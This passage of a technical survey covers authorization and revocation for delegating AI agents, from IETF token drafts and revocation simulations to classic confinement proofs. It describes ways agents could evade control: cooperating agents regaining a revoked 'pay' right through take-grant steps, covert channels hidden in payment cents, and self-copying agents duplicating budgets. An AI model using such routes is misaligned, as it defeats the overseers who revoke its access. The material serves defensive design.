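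The comparison is easy for numbers and lists but difficult for anything richer. The first version of the IETF draft, from March 2026, also allowed limits written as logical expressions, and included a warning about how they could go wrong. A parent might have the limit `amount < 10000`, and a child might extend it to this:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

The child's expression starts with the parent's, so a careless check would accept it as narrower. But the child's expression permits any amount under a million, a hundred times the parent's limit. Version 01 drops these expressions from the core format. Anyone who adds a richer kind of limit has to supply a procedure for comparing parent and child that never accepts a wider child.

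Niyikiza says formal verification of the comparison rules is still in progress. An automated search found no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values, but it did not cover larger cases.

### Proof of possession

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. Zagidulin and Caballero consider such tokens too dangerous for agents at any layer, because they tend to turn up in logs and in agents' context windows, and a clever prompt may get an agent to reveal one.

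Niyikiza's tokens require proof of possession. For each tool call, sub-agent B signs the name of the tool, the exact arguments and the time with its private key. Someone who copies the token can't make a new request without that key. If they record a whole request, they can't change the payee, but they could resend it within about a minute. For payments and other actions with side effects, the reference monitor must therefore remember which requests it has already accepted.

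The security researcher Neil Madden questioned this part of the design on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. Sub-agent B receives the accounts agent's token as part of the chain, and that token remains valid. With a macaroon, sub-agent B would never get the stronger tag. Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that sub-agent B can't use the accounts agent's token because it lacks that agent's private key. Keeping that token valid was deliberate, since an agent that hands out several narrow tasks usually needs to continue its own work.

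The answer solves the problem with sub-agent B, provided that nobody shares private keys. It also confirms that the draft has the same limitation as macaroons when the accounts agent misbehaves, because that agent has both the parent token and its key.

Zagidulin and Caballero recommend keeping the key in a separate component that is more predictable than the agent and signs on its behalf. If the company ran that component for the accounts agent, the manager could set it not to sign payments over 200 dollars, and the agent could not use its stronger token without a signature.

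### Limits on passing tokens further

The issuer can also limit the length of a chain of tokens. The first token has depth 0, and each child's depth is one higher than its parent's. Every token includes a maximum depth, which can be lower than its parent's maximum but not higher. If the accounts agent's token has a maximum depth of 1, the agent can make a token for sub-agent B, but sub-agent B can't make one for anyone else.

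This limits the chain but doesn't necessarily stop sub-agent B from sharing its access. Zagidulin and Caballero argue that banning further delegation is a mistake, because the recipient can always relay someone else's requests or share its key, and the overseer then can't see it happening. Niyikiza partly agrees and advises issuers to allow some further delegation, since agents that can't make a narrower token may reuse the broad one.

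A generous maximum also creates a risk. Every agent in the chain chooses what to pass on, so a compromised one could narrow a token to suit an attacker, such as by limiting the payee to the attacker's preferred supplier. The reference monitor would accept the narrowed token because its permissions are still within those of its parent.

### What the draft leaves to others

The draft's base format for agent permissions includes neither human approval nor revocation. Someone who wants approval before a payment has to define who may approve it, exactly which request they are approving, how recent the approval must be, and how the requirement carries over to child tokens that an agent makes. For revocation, the draft mostly relies on short token lifetimes, and suggests that a companion document could define a way for an overseer to revoke a token together with all its descendants.

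Niyikiza also lists threats that the tokens don't address:

- An issuer that is malicious, or has lost its signing key, can create tokens with any permissions.
- A faulty reference monitor may skip the checks.
- A thief with an agent's private key can do everything its token permits until it expires.
- An attacker who obtains the model's weights or instructions may be able to predict or manipulate what it does.
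- An agent can misuse the access it legitimately has.

Misuse of legitimate access is the most relevant threat for the accounts agent. The tokens control which calls the agent can make, but not how often or in what order. A forwarder can keep a running total of payments, but a token that several services check independently can't store one, so the payment system has to keep the total.

### Biscuit and UCAN

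Two older formats also let holders make weaker tokens offline and use public keys, so services other than the issuer can check them.

Biscuit, now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, is the closer of the two to a macaroon. A token is a list of blocks, and a holder narrows its permissions by adding a block with more checks. Each block is signed with a one-time key, and removing a block invalidates the signature. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add more blocks. Biscuit writes permissions and checks in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, which allows more elaborate rules than lists and ranges. However, a Biscuit is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it.

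*User Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) Specification*, by Gozalishvili, Holmgren and colleagues, describes a scheme that works more like Niyikiza's design. It uses a chain of signed certificates, called delegations, each of which passes access from one key holder to the next. A delegation names the resource, a command such as creating a blog post, and limits on the command's arguments. The resource's owner signs the first certificate, so the scheme needs no authorization server. An earlier delegator can revoke access by sending a signed message to the service, but the specification describes this as a last resort and recommends short expiry times instead.

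| Format | How a holder gets a weaker token | Who can check it | Does a stolen copy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | Asks the authorization server | The service, with the server's public key or by asking it | Usually |
| Macaroon | Adds a caveat | Only the issuing service | Yes, unless a caveat requires a key |
| Biscuit | Adds a block | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes |
| UCAN | Signs a new certificate | Anyone with the public keys in the chain | Not without the holder's private key |
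| Niyikiza's draft | Signs a new token | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Not without the holder's private key |

*Macaroons* (Madden, 2024) shows how a macaroon can serve as an OAuth token, with the scope and expiry time as caveats. DPoP, an OAuth extension, ties an ordinary access token to a private key. This prevents the use of stolen copies but doesn't let the holder narrow the token.

It is too early to tell which format agents will use across organisations. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to adopt macaroons, and other proposals compete with Niyikiza's draft. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record of the delegation chain to ordinary OAuth tokens. The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) takes nearly the same approach as Niyikiza's and is meant to converge with it.

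For the finance manager, offline tokens mainly help with sub-agent B, because the company can give an outside firm narrow access without running a proxy or registering the firm anywhere. They help much less with the accounts agent, where she is better off with a forwarder, a rule at the accounting service, or an authorization server that the agent must keep returning to. Each of these lets her reduce access the agent already has.

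## How quickly and how completely does a revocation take effect?

If the finance manager revokes the accounts agent's access at noon, some of its calls may still succeed at 12:01. A forwarder inside the company's software can block the next request, but most outside services rely on a token issued earlier, and the revocation may take a while to reach them. Work that the agent started before noon can also continue after every service has stopped accepting the token.

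### How many calls get through

Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second. The number it can still make after a revocation depends on what the services check.

- *Expiry time.* Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves and never contact the server that issued it. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the manager revokes it just after the agent receives it, the agent can make 10 × 900 = 9,000 more calls. Shorter tokens reduce the number but need more renewals. A one-minute token allows 600 calls and needs 15 times as many renewals.
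- *Central check.* The service contacts a central server before it allows each call. If the server's records take two seconds to update, the agent can make 10 × 2 = 20 more calls. But every call has to wait for the answer, and when the central server is down, the service must either refuse everyone or let calls through unchecked.
- *Operation budget.* Each token covers 50 operations, and then the agent has to request another. The server refuses once the manager has revoked the agent's access, so the agent can make at most 50 more calls, which takes five seconds. The cost is one renewal for every 50 calls.

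The figures for expiry and budgets are worst cases. A revocation at a random moment leaves, on average, about half the token's lifetime or call budget, which is enough for 4,500 more calls with expiry or 25 with a budget.

OAuth's standard request for revoking a token goes to the authorization server, so a service that never contacts that server will keep accepting the token until it expires. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that, according to the OAuth standard itself, a revocation may reach some servers later than others.

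A budget looks best for an agent that makes ten calls a second, but it can be the worst choice for a slow one. If the accounts agent makes a payment every ten minutes, a 15-minute token allows at most two more payments, while a budget of 50 payments would last more than eight hours. The simplest solution is to use both limits, so that the token stops working after 15 minutes or five payments, whichever comes first.

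A budget also counts every call the same. Fifty ledger reads may do no harm, but fifty payments of $5,000 come to $250,000. The company could set separate budgets for each token, such as 200 reads and one payment. One central system has to keep the count, as with a limit on total spending, because gateways that count separately would each allow the full budget.

Budgets are especially useful for tokens that agents narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation down such chains of tokens "largely unsolved". It recommends capping the number of operations to limit the damage an agent can do before a revocation takes effect.

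### The simulations in "The Bureaucracy of Speed"

A token is a stored copy of a decision that the issuer made earlier. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a computer with several processors, each of which keeps its own copies of data from shared memory. When one processor changes a value, the other copies are out of date until something replaces or discards them. Chip designers have several ways to handle this, and Parakhin uses them to derive the maximum number of unauthorised calls under four methods of revocation. In these formulas, *v* is the number of calls an agent makes per unit of time:

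```
notify every agent:        v × network delay
check periodically:        v × (network delay + time between checks)
wait for expiry:           v × token lifetime
operation budget of n:     n
```

Only the operation budget sets a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If an agent has used *k* of its *n* operations when the manager revokes its access, it has *n* − *k* left, and working faster only uses them up sooner. The limit applies to each token separately, so ten sub-agents with budgets of 50 each could perform 500 operations in total.

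Parakhin then simulated the four methods in three scenarios, with time divided into ticks, and ran each combination ten times.

- *Banking.* Ten agents in a three-level chain of delegation each have a 50% chance of acting on every tick. The issuer revokes their access at tick 100.
- *Customer records.* One agent makes 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes its access at the very start.
- *Anomaly.* Activity jumps to 12 calls per tick at tick 50. Nobody orders a revocation, but a monitor detects the change and triggers one.

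| Average unauthorised calls | Banking | Customer records | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every agent | 14.9 | 500 | 108.0 |
| Check periodically | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Wait for expiry | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation budget | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The budget's 120-fold advantage over expiry in the customer-records scenario follows directly from the settings. At 100 calls per tick, a 60-tick token allows 6,000 calls, compared with 50 under the budget, so the simulation mostly confirms that the program follows the formulas. The 184-fold advantage in the anomaly scenario is even less informative, because the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no token could expire before it ended.

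The banking scenario is more informative about slow agents. The budget did slightly worse there than expiry, but expiry had lucky timing because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the issuer revoked them.

Parakhin recommends against time-limited credentials for agents that make more than about ten calls a second. The results support adding an operation budget for such agents, but not dropping the time limit. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations on whatever does the most damage. The simulations had at most ten agents and no network failures, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a notice gets lost.

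### When a revocation arrives but nothing changes

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested what happens when a notice gets lost near the end of its journey. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's software queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway that could accept the old permission starts refusing it.
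6. No forbidden effect occurs at any of those gateways during a stated period.

Their test system had eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the issuer saw no sign of a problem. Of 225 calls in total, 112 reached the four cut-off gateways, which let all of them through. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and in all 30 again when the researchers rebuilt the system on new machines.

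The proportion of about half has no wider meaning, because the researchers decided in advance which calls would go to which gateway. The more important result is that the issuer could not tell whether the gateways were refusing calls. Stages one to four look the same either way, so evidence from those stages cannot prove that a revocation worked.

The same problem occurred with a working AI agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it reached only the receivers, 344 later calls went through and made 145 changes to files and databases.

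A "revoked" message on the finance manager's screen may therefore mean only that a server has stored her request. She could check whether the revocation has taken effect by getting confirmation from every gateway, or by having someone try a harmless call with the old token.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

A lost revocation message is less dangerous if access ends by default. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials for sub-agents that remain valid only while the parent agent keeps sending signed proofs that it is still running. A service checks the latest proof using a stored public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact a central server. If the parent stops, its sub-agents soon lose access, even if nobody can reach them.

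If a service accepts each heartbeat for ten seconds, a sub-agent that makes ten calls a second can make at most 100 more calls after the parent's last heartbeat, plus a few if the clocks are out of sync. But a crash or a network fault also cuts off sub-agents that have done nothing wrong. A shorter interval speeds up revocation but makes these interruptions more likely.

The finance manager needs a component under her own control to send separate heartbeats for payments and for the ledger, so that she can stop the payment heartbeat and leave the ledger heartbeat on. Heartbeats from the accounts agent would not help, because she wants the agent to keep running, and it would keep sending them.

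### Why work continues after everything has stopped

Suppose that at 11:50 the accounts agent tells the bank to pay a supplier at 6 p.m., queues a batch of entries at the online accounting service, and uses its token to obtain a second token for sub-agent B. At noon the manager cancels the agent's task, ends its process and revokes its token. All three steps succeed, but the accounting service still posts the entries, sub-agent B still has access, and the bank still sends the money at 6 p.m.

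Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain what each of these steps leaves open.

| Confirmation | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | The software accepted or attempted the cancellation | Running operations, sub-agents, messages already sent |
| Process ended | One program has stopped | Queued jobs, scheduled payments, programs elsewhere |
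| Token revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, work that a service has already accepted |

Cancellation is often only a request. Zhu and Wang point out that this is true of both the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a standard for passing tasks between agents. Cancellation can't be guaranteed because nobody can recall a payment that has already gone through. But stop controls may also do less than advertised. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully prevented further effects after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

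Ending a process leaves a similar gap, because programs it started can keep running in the background. *ContractWarden* (2026) describes a system that tracks all of an agent's programs together and keeps the agent's restrictions in place until the last program exits.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Does Authorization End?* that authorisation has ended only when it can produce no new authorisation and nothing already authorised can still cause a forbidden effect. To revoke access completely, the overseer therefore has to block new uses and either stop earlier work or wait for it to finish.

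### Root-scoped quiescence, step by step

Zhu and Wang designed a procedure for checking that a particular grant of access can no longer cause anything new, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which an agent's other permissions come, such as the finance department's grant to the accounts agent. Work that depends on a different grant can continue.

Every grant has a version number. Suppose the finance department's grant is at version 7. At noon, a central ledger retires version 7 and, in the same step, records a fixed list of every service the grant could reach and every message already in transit between them. This step is called the **cut**. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to issue, delegate or widen any permission. But the cut doesn't block payments, because the bank may not have been notified yet and the agent's existing token still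 works there.

Each service on the list then installs its own barrier. The bank writes its barrier into the log where it records accepted payments. It refuses any request under version 7 that comes after the barrier in the log, and issues a receipt for each outstanding or late request that came before it. Because the bank uses only the order of its own log, its clock doesn't have to agree with anyone else's.

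The barrier stops the six o'clock payment if the bank checks authorisation again before it sends the money. If the bank treated its acceptance at 11:50 as final, the money still goes out, and the bank's receipt shows that it accepted the payment before the barrier. The manager would then have to ask the bank separately to cancel the payment. The procedure can report success in both cases, because it only establishes that the old grant can't lead to any new commitments.

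**Messages in transit.** Suppose the accounting service sends the bank a payment request and then reports that it has no work left. The bank reports the same just before the request arrives. Both reports are true, even though a payment request was still in transit. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier. The sender records each message it sends, and the recipient records each one as accepted, refused or expired. The check succeeds only if every message sent before the cut has exactly one of these outcomes. Comparing the total number of messages sent with the total number of outcomes would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

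**The verdict.** A separate program checks the signed reports from all the services and gives one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every service has installed its barrier and all the earlier work and messages are accounted for.
- *Not quiescent* means that there is evidence of something that can still act, such as an open job.
- *Indeterminate* means that some evidence is missing or contradictory.

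A missing report never counts as a success, however long the wait. If the bookkeeping firm doesn't respond, the verdict stays indeterminate, and the manager knows to check with the firm.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zhu and Wang prove that a verdict of quiescent is never wrong if nine assumptions hold. Two more assumptions ensure that the procedure eventually reaches that verdict. The proof allows for an agent that tries to keep its access, and for crashes, delays and repeated messages.

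Several of the proof's nine assumptions are hard for the services to meet. The list of services must be complete. Each service must be able to trace each piece of work to the grant that authorised it, and its barrier must cover every route to an effect. The proof also assumes that the services report honestly.

If a service offers neither a full list of outstanding work nor a barrier, it is impossible to guarantee that a revocation has taken full effect. For example, a bank with no pending payments looks the same from outside as a bank with one delayed payment that it doesn't disclose. A checking program can't tell them apart, so the only correct verdict is "indeterminate."

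Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the most useful comparison, a separate process had already scheduled an operation when the researchers tried to stop it:

| Response | Cases | Did the late operation take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Yes |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | No, in both |

The barrier also held after a restart and when a process tried to act on an outdated copy of the records. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separate checking program gave the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

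These tests are good evidence that the barrier is what stops late operations. They don't show that the procedure would work with real banks or software services, because everything ran locally and the effects were only entries in a file. To use the procedure, a company would first have to persuade each of its providers to add a barrier and issue receipts.

Agents that modify or copy themselves complicate revocation further. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), Zhu and Wang consider an agent with a payment budget of 100 units that creates two successors. If each successor receives a copy of the budget, together they can spend 200 units. An offline successor may also reconnect with an old permission after the manager has revoked the original agent's access. Zhu and Wang propose dividing the budget between the successors and checking an agent's full ancestry whenever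 it tries to do something that needs permission. An agent restored from an old copy counts as a new one and does not inherit its earlier access.

### Cutting off too much

The manager can also make the opposite mistake and stop work that someone else has authorised. Suppose the accounts agent and the purchasing department's agent use the same matching agent, which compares invoices with orders. The matching agent passes scanned invoices to an extraction agent, which reads the text.

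```
company -> accounts agent   -> matching agent -> extraction agent
company -> purchasing agent -> matching agent
```

Both departments have given the matching agent permission to read invoices. When the manager withdraws the accounts agent's delegation, a simple system might revoke the matching agent's access and every permission derived from it. The purchasing department's work would then stop, even though nobody withdrew the permission it gave.

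Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose access. If *G* is the graph of delegations, reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some chain of valid delegations connects to the company. When someone withdraws a delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

The backslash means "except for", so *T* contains the agents that had a chain before and have none afterwards. Before the manager acts, all four agents are in reach(*G*). After she withdraws the link from the accounts agent to the matching agent, all four still have a chain, because the one through purchasing remains. *T* is therefore empty, and no agent loses permission to read invoices.

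*T* can differ for each permission. Suppose the accounts agent had also let the matching agent make payments, and purchasing had not. For payments, the only chain to the matching agent runs through the accounts agent, so *T* contains the matching agent. The matching agent loses the permission to pay and keeps the permission to read, as the manager wants.

When the company withdraws several delegations at once, the system has to remove all the withdrawn links before checking which agents are still connected. For example, withdrawing both departments' delegations should end the matching and extraction agents' access. But if the system works out the effect of each withdrawal separately, both agents keep their access, because each calculation leaves the other chain in place. In almost 40,000 random tests, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost access about 21% of the time.

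A system can also revoke too little when it covers only one organisation. If an outside firm runs the extraction agent, the company's records may not show that the agent's access depends on the withdrawn delegation.

To test how often these errors occur, Liu, Yu and Jiang recorded the delegations in 25 combinations of workflow and input, using workflows built with the agent framework LangGraph. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received access from more than one other agent. The researchers simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link was correct in 35.7% of them, and revoking only within one organisation was correct in 49.0%. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid source of access. *VERA*'s rule preserved the agent's access in all 320, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn link always removed it.

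The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't measure how common such errors are in practice. But shared agents seem common. Of 47 graphs the researchers extracted from other people's LangGraph applications, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one parent.

*VERA*'s rule assumes that either department's permission is enough. If the matching agent needed approval from both, losing one would end its access. The rule also doesn't deliver revocations, so they can still be delayed or lost, as described above.

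It also doesn't settle what happens to work already under way. If the matching agent is halfway through a job for the accounts agent, its separate permission from purchasing doesn't automatically cover that job. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, the job can continue only if the system decides afresh that purchasing's grant covers it and records the switch. The job must also stay the same and gain no new access. Otherwise the shared agent could become the "sock puppet" that Karp warned about.

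### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To apply *VERA*'s rule, a system needs a record of who granted what to whom. A list of current permissions is much simpler, but it leaves out information needed to handle a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pairs of situations that look the same until someone revokes a grant.

Suppose the company gives the accounts agent permission to read invoices, and the accounts agent passes that permission on to the matching agent. In a second case, the company has also given the matching agent permission directly. The list of permissions is identical in both cases, but if the company revokes the accounts agent's permission, the matching agent should lose access in the first case and keep it in the second.

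Choi and colleagues calculate how much information a system has to keep. For *N* agents and a single permission, a system without revocation needs about *N* bits, one per agent to record whether it has the permission. With revocation, it may need about *N*² bits, because any agent could have received the permission from any other. For 100 agents, that is 10,000 bits instead of 100. This is still tiny for a database, but it matters more if a language model has to track permissions in its own notes, since a short summary can easily leave out a grant that looks redundant.

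The test used pairs of situations with opposite correct answers, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly when it had the full history. With a short summary instead, it could not get any pair right, because the two situations in each pair had identical summaries. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly when they had to update their own notes as events came in, and 94 and 88 when they received an exact record.

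The company should therefore keep the record of grants outside the model and have a reference monitor check it before each action. In two separate sets of runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions when the check was only advisory and eight when it was binding. All eight took effect under the advisory check. The binding check blocked all eight, though it did not improve the model's decisions.

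## What has been proved about confining untrusted programs, and on what assumptions?

The tests described so far show only that a check blocks the actions somebody thought to try. If the finance manager revokes the accounts agent's payment permission at noon, she wants to know that no sequence of requests will let it pay anyone afterwards. Only a proof can cover every possible sequence. Computer scientists have proved such theorems since the 1970s, but each theorem is about a simplified description of a system, and it helps the manager only if her own system fits that description.

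### Can an algorithm tell whether a permission will leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table. It has a row for every user or program and a column for everything they might use, and each cell lists the rights that one has over the other. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks for certain rights and, if it finds them, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

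```
confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if owner has "own" over file:
        give friend "read" over file
```

A right *leaks* when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks aren't always bad, since people share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trustworthy people and programs from the table, then asking whether the right can still spread. In the accounts department, the manager would remove herself and the payroll program, then ask whether "pay" could still be added to a new cell.

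Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row of the table, and the right "own" links each row to the next. Other rights record the symbol in each cell and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and one particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can predict every leak. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

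The theorem shows that someone can design rules for which no algorithm can always work out where permissions might spread. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever work this out. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem to a result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it isn't.

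Researchers then looked for the point at which the question becomes answerable. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises the results below, which come from Harrison and colleagues and from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo.

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes |
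| Commands cannot create anything | Yes, but nobody knows a fast general method |
| Commands cannot delete or destroy anything | No |
| Commands cannot delete or destroy anything, and each checks only one condition | Yes |

The fourth row shows that banning deletion doesn't make the question answerable, so the difficulty doesn't come from the ability to revoke permissions. The case in the second row has little practical use, because a command limited to one operation can't both create a file and give it an owner. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its analysis of how hard these one-operation systems are to check. Neither error is in the proof of the main theorem.

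### A small take-grant graph

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that the question is easy for one particular set of rules. A take-grant system is a graph whose arrows carry rights. Some nodes are active, such as programs, and can apply the rules. Others are passive, such as files. As Bishop sets them out, there are four rules:

- *Take.* If A has "take" over B, A can copy any right that B has.
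- *Grant.* If A has "grant" over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- *Create.* A can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- *Remove.* A can give up rights of its own.

Suppose the manager has removed the accounts agent's permission to pay but has forgotten about the sub-agent.

```
accounts agent   --grant-->  sub-agent
sub-agent        --pay-->    bank
payroll program  --pay-->    bank
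```

The accounts agent can give rights to the sub-agent but has no "take" right over it, so it may seem unable to get "pay" back. If the two cooperate, however, four steps are enough:

1. The accounts agent creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The accounts agent gives the sub-agent "grant" over the folder.
3. The sub-agent gives the folder "pay" over the bank.
4. The accounts agent takes "pay" from the folder.

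A similar trick works for a "take" arrow. Two active nodes with either kind of arrow between them can therefore share every right they have, whichever way the arrow points. If "take" and "grant" arrows join only active nodes, the general rule is short. Write *x* ~ *s* if *x* and *s* are the same node or some chain of these arrows connects them, ignoring direction. Then

```
x can get right r over y   if and only if
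some s with x ~ s has r over y at the start
```

When the graph has passive nodes, the direction of the arrows also matters, but an algorithm can still decide every case in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the manager also removes the sub-agent's "pay", only the payroll program still has it. No chain connects the payroll program to either agent, so neither agent can ever get "pay", however many new nodes they create.

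This is compatible with the 1976 theorem, in which Harrison and colleagues showed that no single algorithm works for every possible set of rules. Lipton and Snyder fixed four rules in advance, and these are too weak to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine.

Bishop also gives the conditions for theft, in which a node gains a right although nobody who had it at the start gives it away. The accounts agent could steal "pay" from the sub-agent only if it could get "take" over the sub-agent. Nobody in the graph has that right, so the four steps need the sub-agent's help. That requirement may be less reassuring when the sub-agent runs on a language model than when it is an ordinary program, because a persuasive message from the accounts agent might be enough to get its help. So the manager should use the version of the test that assumes everyone cooperates.

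The "remove" rule only lets a node give up its own rights, so when she revokes a right, she changes the graph from outside the rules and has to run the sharing test again on the new graph. The test tracks permission, not authority, so it doesn't rule out payments that the accounts agent causes through others.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Information can spread even when permissions don't. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure the program wouldn't pass the data to the program's owner. The company would face this problem if it ran the bookkeeping firm's invoice-matching program on its own computers and wanted to keep its suppliers' bank details from the firm.

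Lampson's simplest solution is to stop the program from calling any other program, including the operating system. This works, but hardly any useful program can run that way. A more practical rule lets the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined as well. If the accounts agent is confined, every untrusted sub-agent it calls must also be confined.

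The trusted programs then have to block every path by which data could get out. Lampson sorts these paths into three kinds:

- *Storage.* The program writes data somewhere its owner can read it, such as a shared file.
- *Legitimate channels.* The program hides data in something its owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service.
- *Covert channels.* The program uses something that nobody meant as a means of communication. For example, it can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program on the same machine can notice the changes in speed.

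Lampson points out that a suitable code can carry a message reliably even over a slow, noisy covert channel, as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver observes.

The accounts agent's payments are a legitimate channel. If the agent can choose the cents in each payment, it can send the payee up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per payment. Lampson's remedy is *masking*, in which the customer determines everything that goes into such a channel. A payment gateway could do this by taking the amount from the approved invoice rather than from the agent.

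Masking a covert channel is harder. The operating system may have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide its real behaviour. Lampson suggested that a customer who finds the overhead too high could settle for limiting how much data can leak. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Boebert's attack and the replies

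In 1984 Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't close even the storage channels without additions. Miller and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two levels of secrecy. Public programs may read and write public memory, but secret programs may only read it, since they could copy secrets there if allowed to write.

In the attack, the public program takes its capability to write to public memory and stores it there. The secret program, which is allowed to read public memory, reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into public memory.

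Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as different operations. The secret program can then receive a capability that lets it read all the data in public memory but not obtain the capability stored there.

Miller and Shapiro show the same defence with two small objects that share a variable. One object can only write to the variable, the other can only read it, and both accept only whole numbers. A program on the writing side can send numbers across but no capabilities, and nothing can come back. Boebert's attack is therefore impossible, but an analyst has to read the objects' code to see this, because the pattern of who holds references to whom might seem to allow it.

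Boebert was wrong about capability systems in general, but Miller and colleagues accept that his attack works on any system that can't distinguish a capability from data. Many of the tokens that AI agents use on the internet, including macaroons, have this weakness, because an agent that can send text can also send the tokens. The company avoids the problem if its own software keeps the tokens and the agent sees only their names.

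According to Miller and Shapiro, other researchers cited Boebert's 1984 paper for years as evidence against capabilities, although he eventually called it "no more than an offhand remark".

Miller and Shapiro also offer a solution, which they compare to a pocket calculator. A buyer can trust a calculator with private figures, even one from a dishonest manufacturer, because no wires come out of it. In the software version, the bookkeeping firm supplies only code. The company puts the code in a *factory*, an object that starts new copies of a program and visibly contains no references of its own. Each copy begins with only the references the company gives it.

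This works for a program the company starts itself, but not for sub-agent B, which already runs on the bookkeeping firm's servers and may have connections the company can't see. Miller and Shapiro also leave covert channels out of their analysis, so although they answer Boebert, they solve only part of the problem Lampson posed.

### Proofs about operating systems

A factory's reliability depends on the system that runs it. In 2000 Shapiro and Weber published a proof that the confinement mechanism works in EROS, a research operating system. EROS had a component called a constructor that checked which capabilities a new program would start with. In an email that Brunswick (2005) quotes, Shapiro describes one group of these capabilities as harmless because they are transitively read-only. A program can read through such a capability, and through any others it obtains that way, but it cannot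 write through any of them.

Brunswick asked what would stop something that looked read-only from secretly saving data. Shapiro (2005) replied that the kernel, the core of the operating system, implements every type of object that these capabilities can name. A capability for sending messages to another program doesn't qualify.

The EROS proof covers only the design. In slides, Shapiro (2004) lists the confinement mechanism as verified and adds that the implementation is not verified "and won't be". A programming mistake in EROS could therefore have broken confinement without contradicting the theorem.

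seL4, a small kernel that also uses capabilities, has proofs about its actual code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved in 2009 that its C code does what its specification requires, provided that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. In 2011 Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, used that result to prove two theorems about access.

Both theorems start from a policy *P*, which lists the kinds of access that each component of the system may have to each other component. Let *A*(*s*) be all the access that exists when the kernel is in state *s*. The theorem on *authority confinement* is that no call to the kernel can take access outside the policy:

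```
if A(s) ⊆ P before a call, then A(s') ⊆ P after it
```

Under the *integrity* theorem, a call changes only what *P* allows the calling component to change. Both theorems hold for any single call, so they also hold for any sequence of calls under the same policy. They assume nothing about the calling component's code, which could be a copy of Linux with millions of lines or a program that an AI agent wrote a minute ago.

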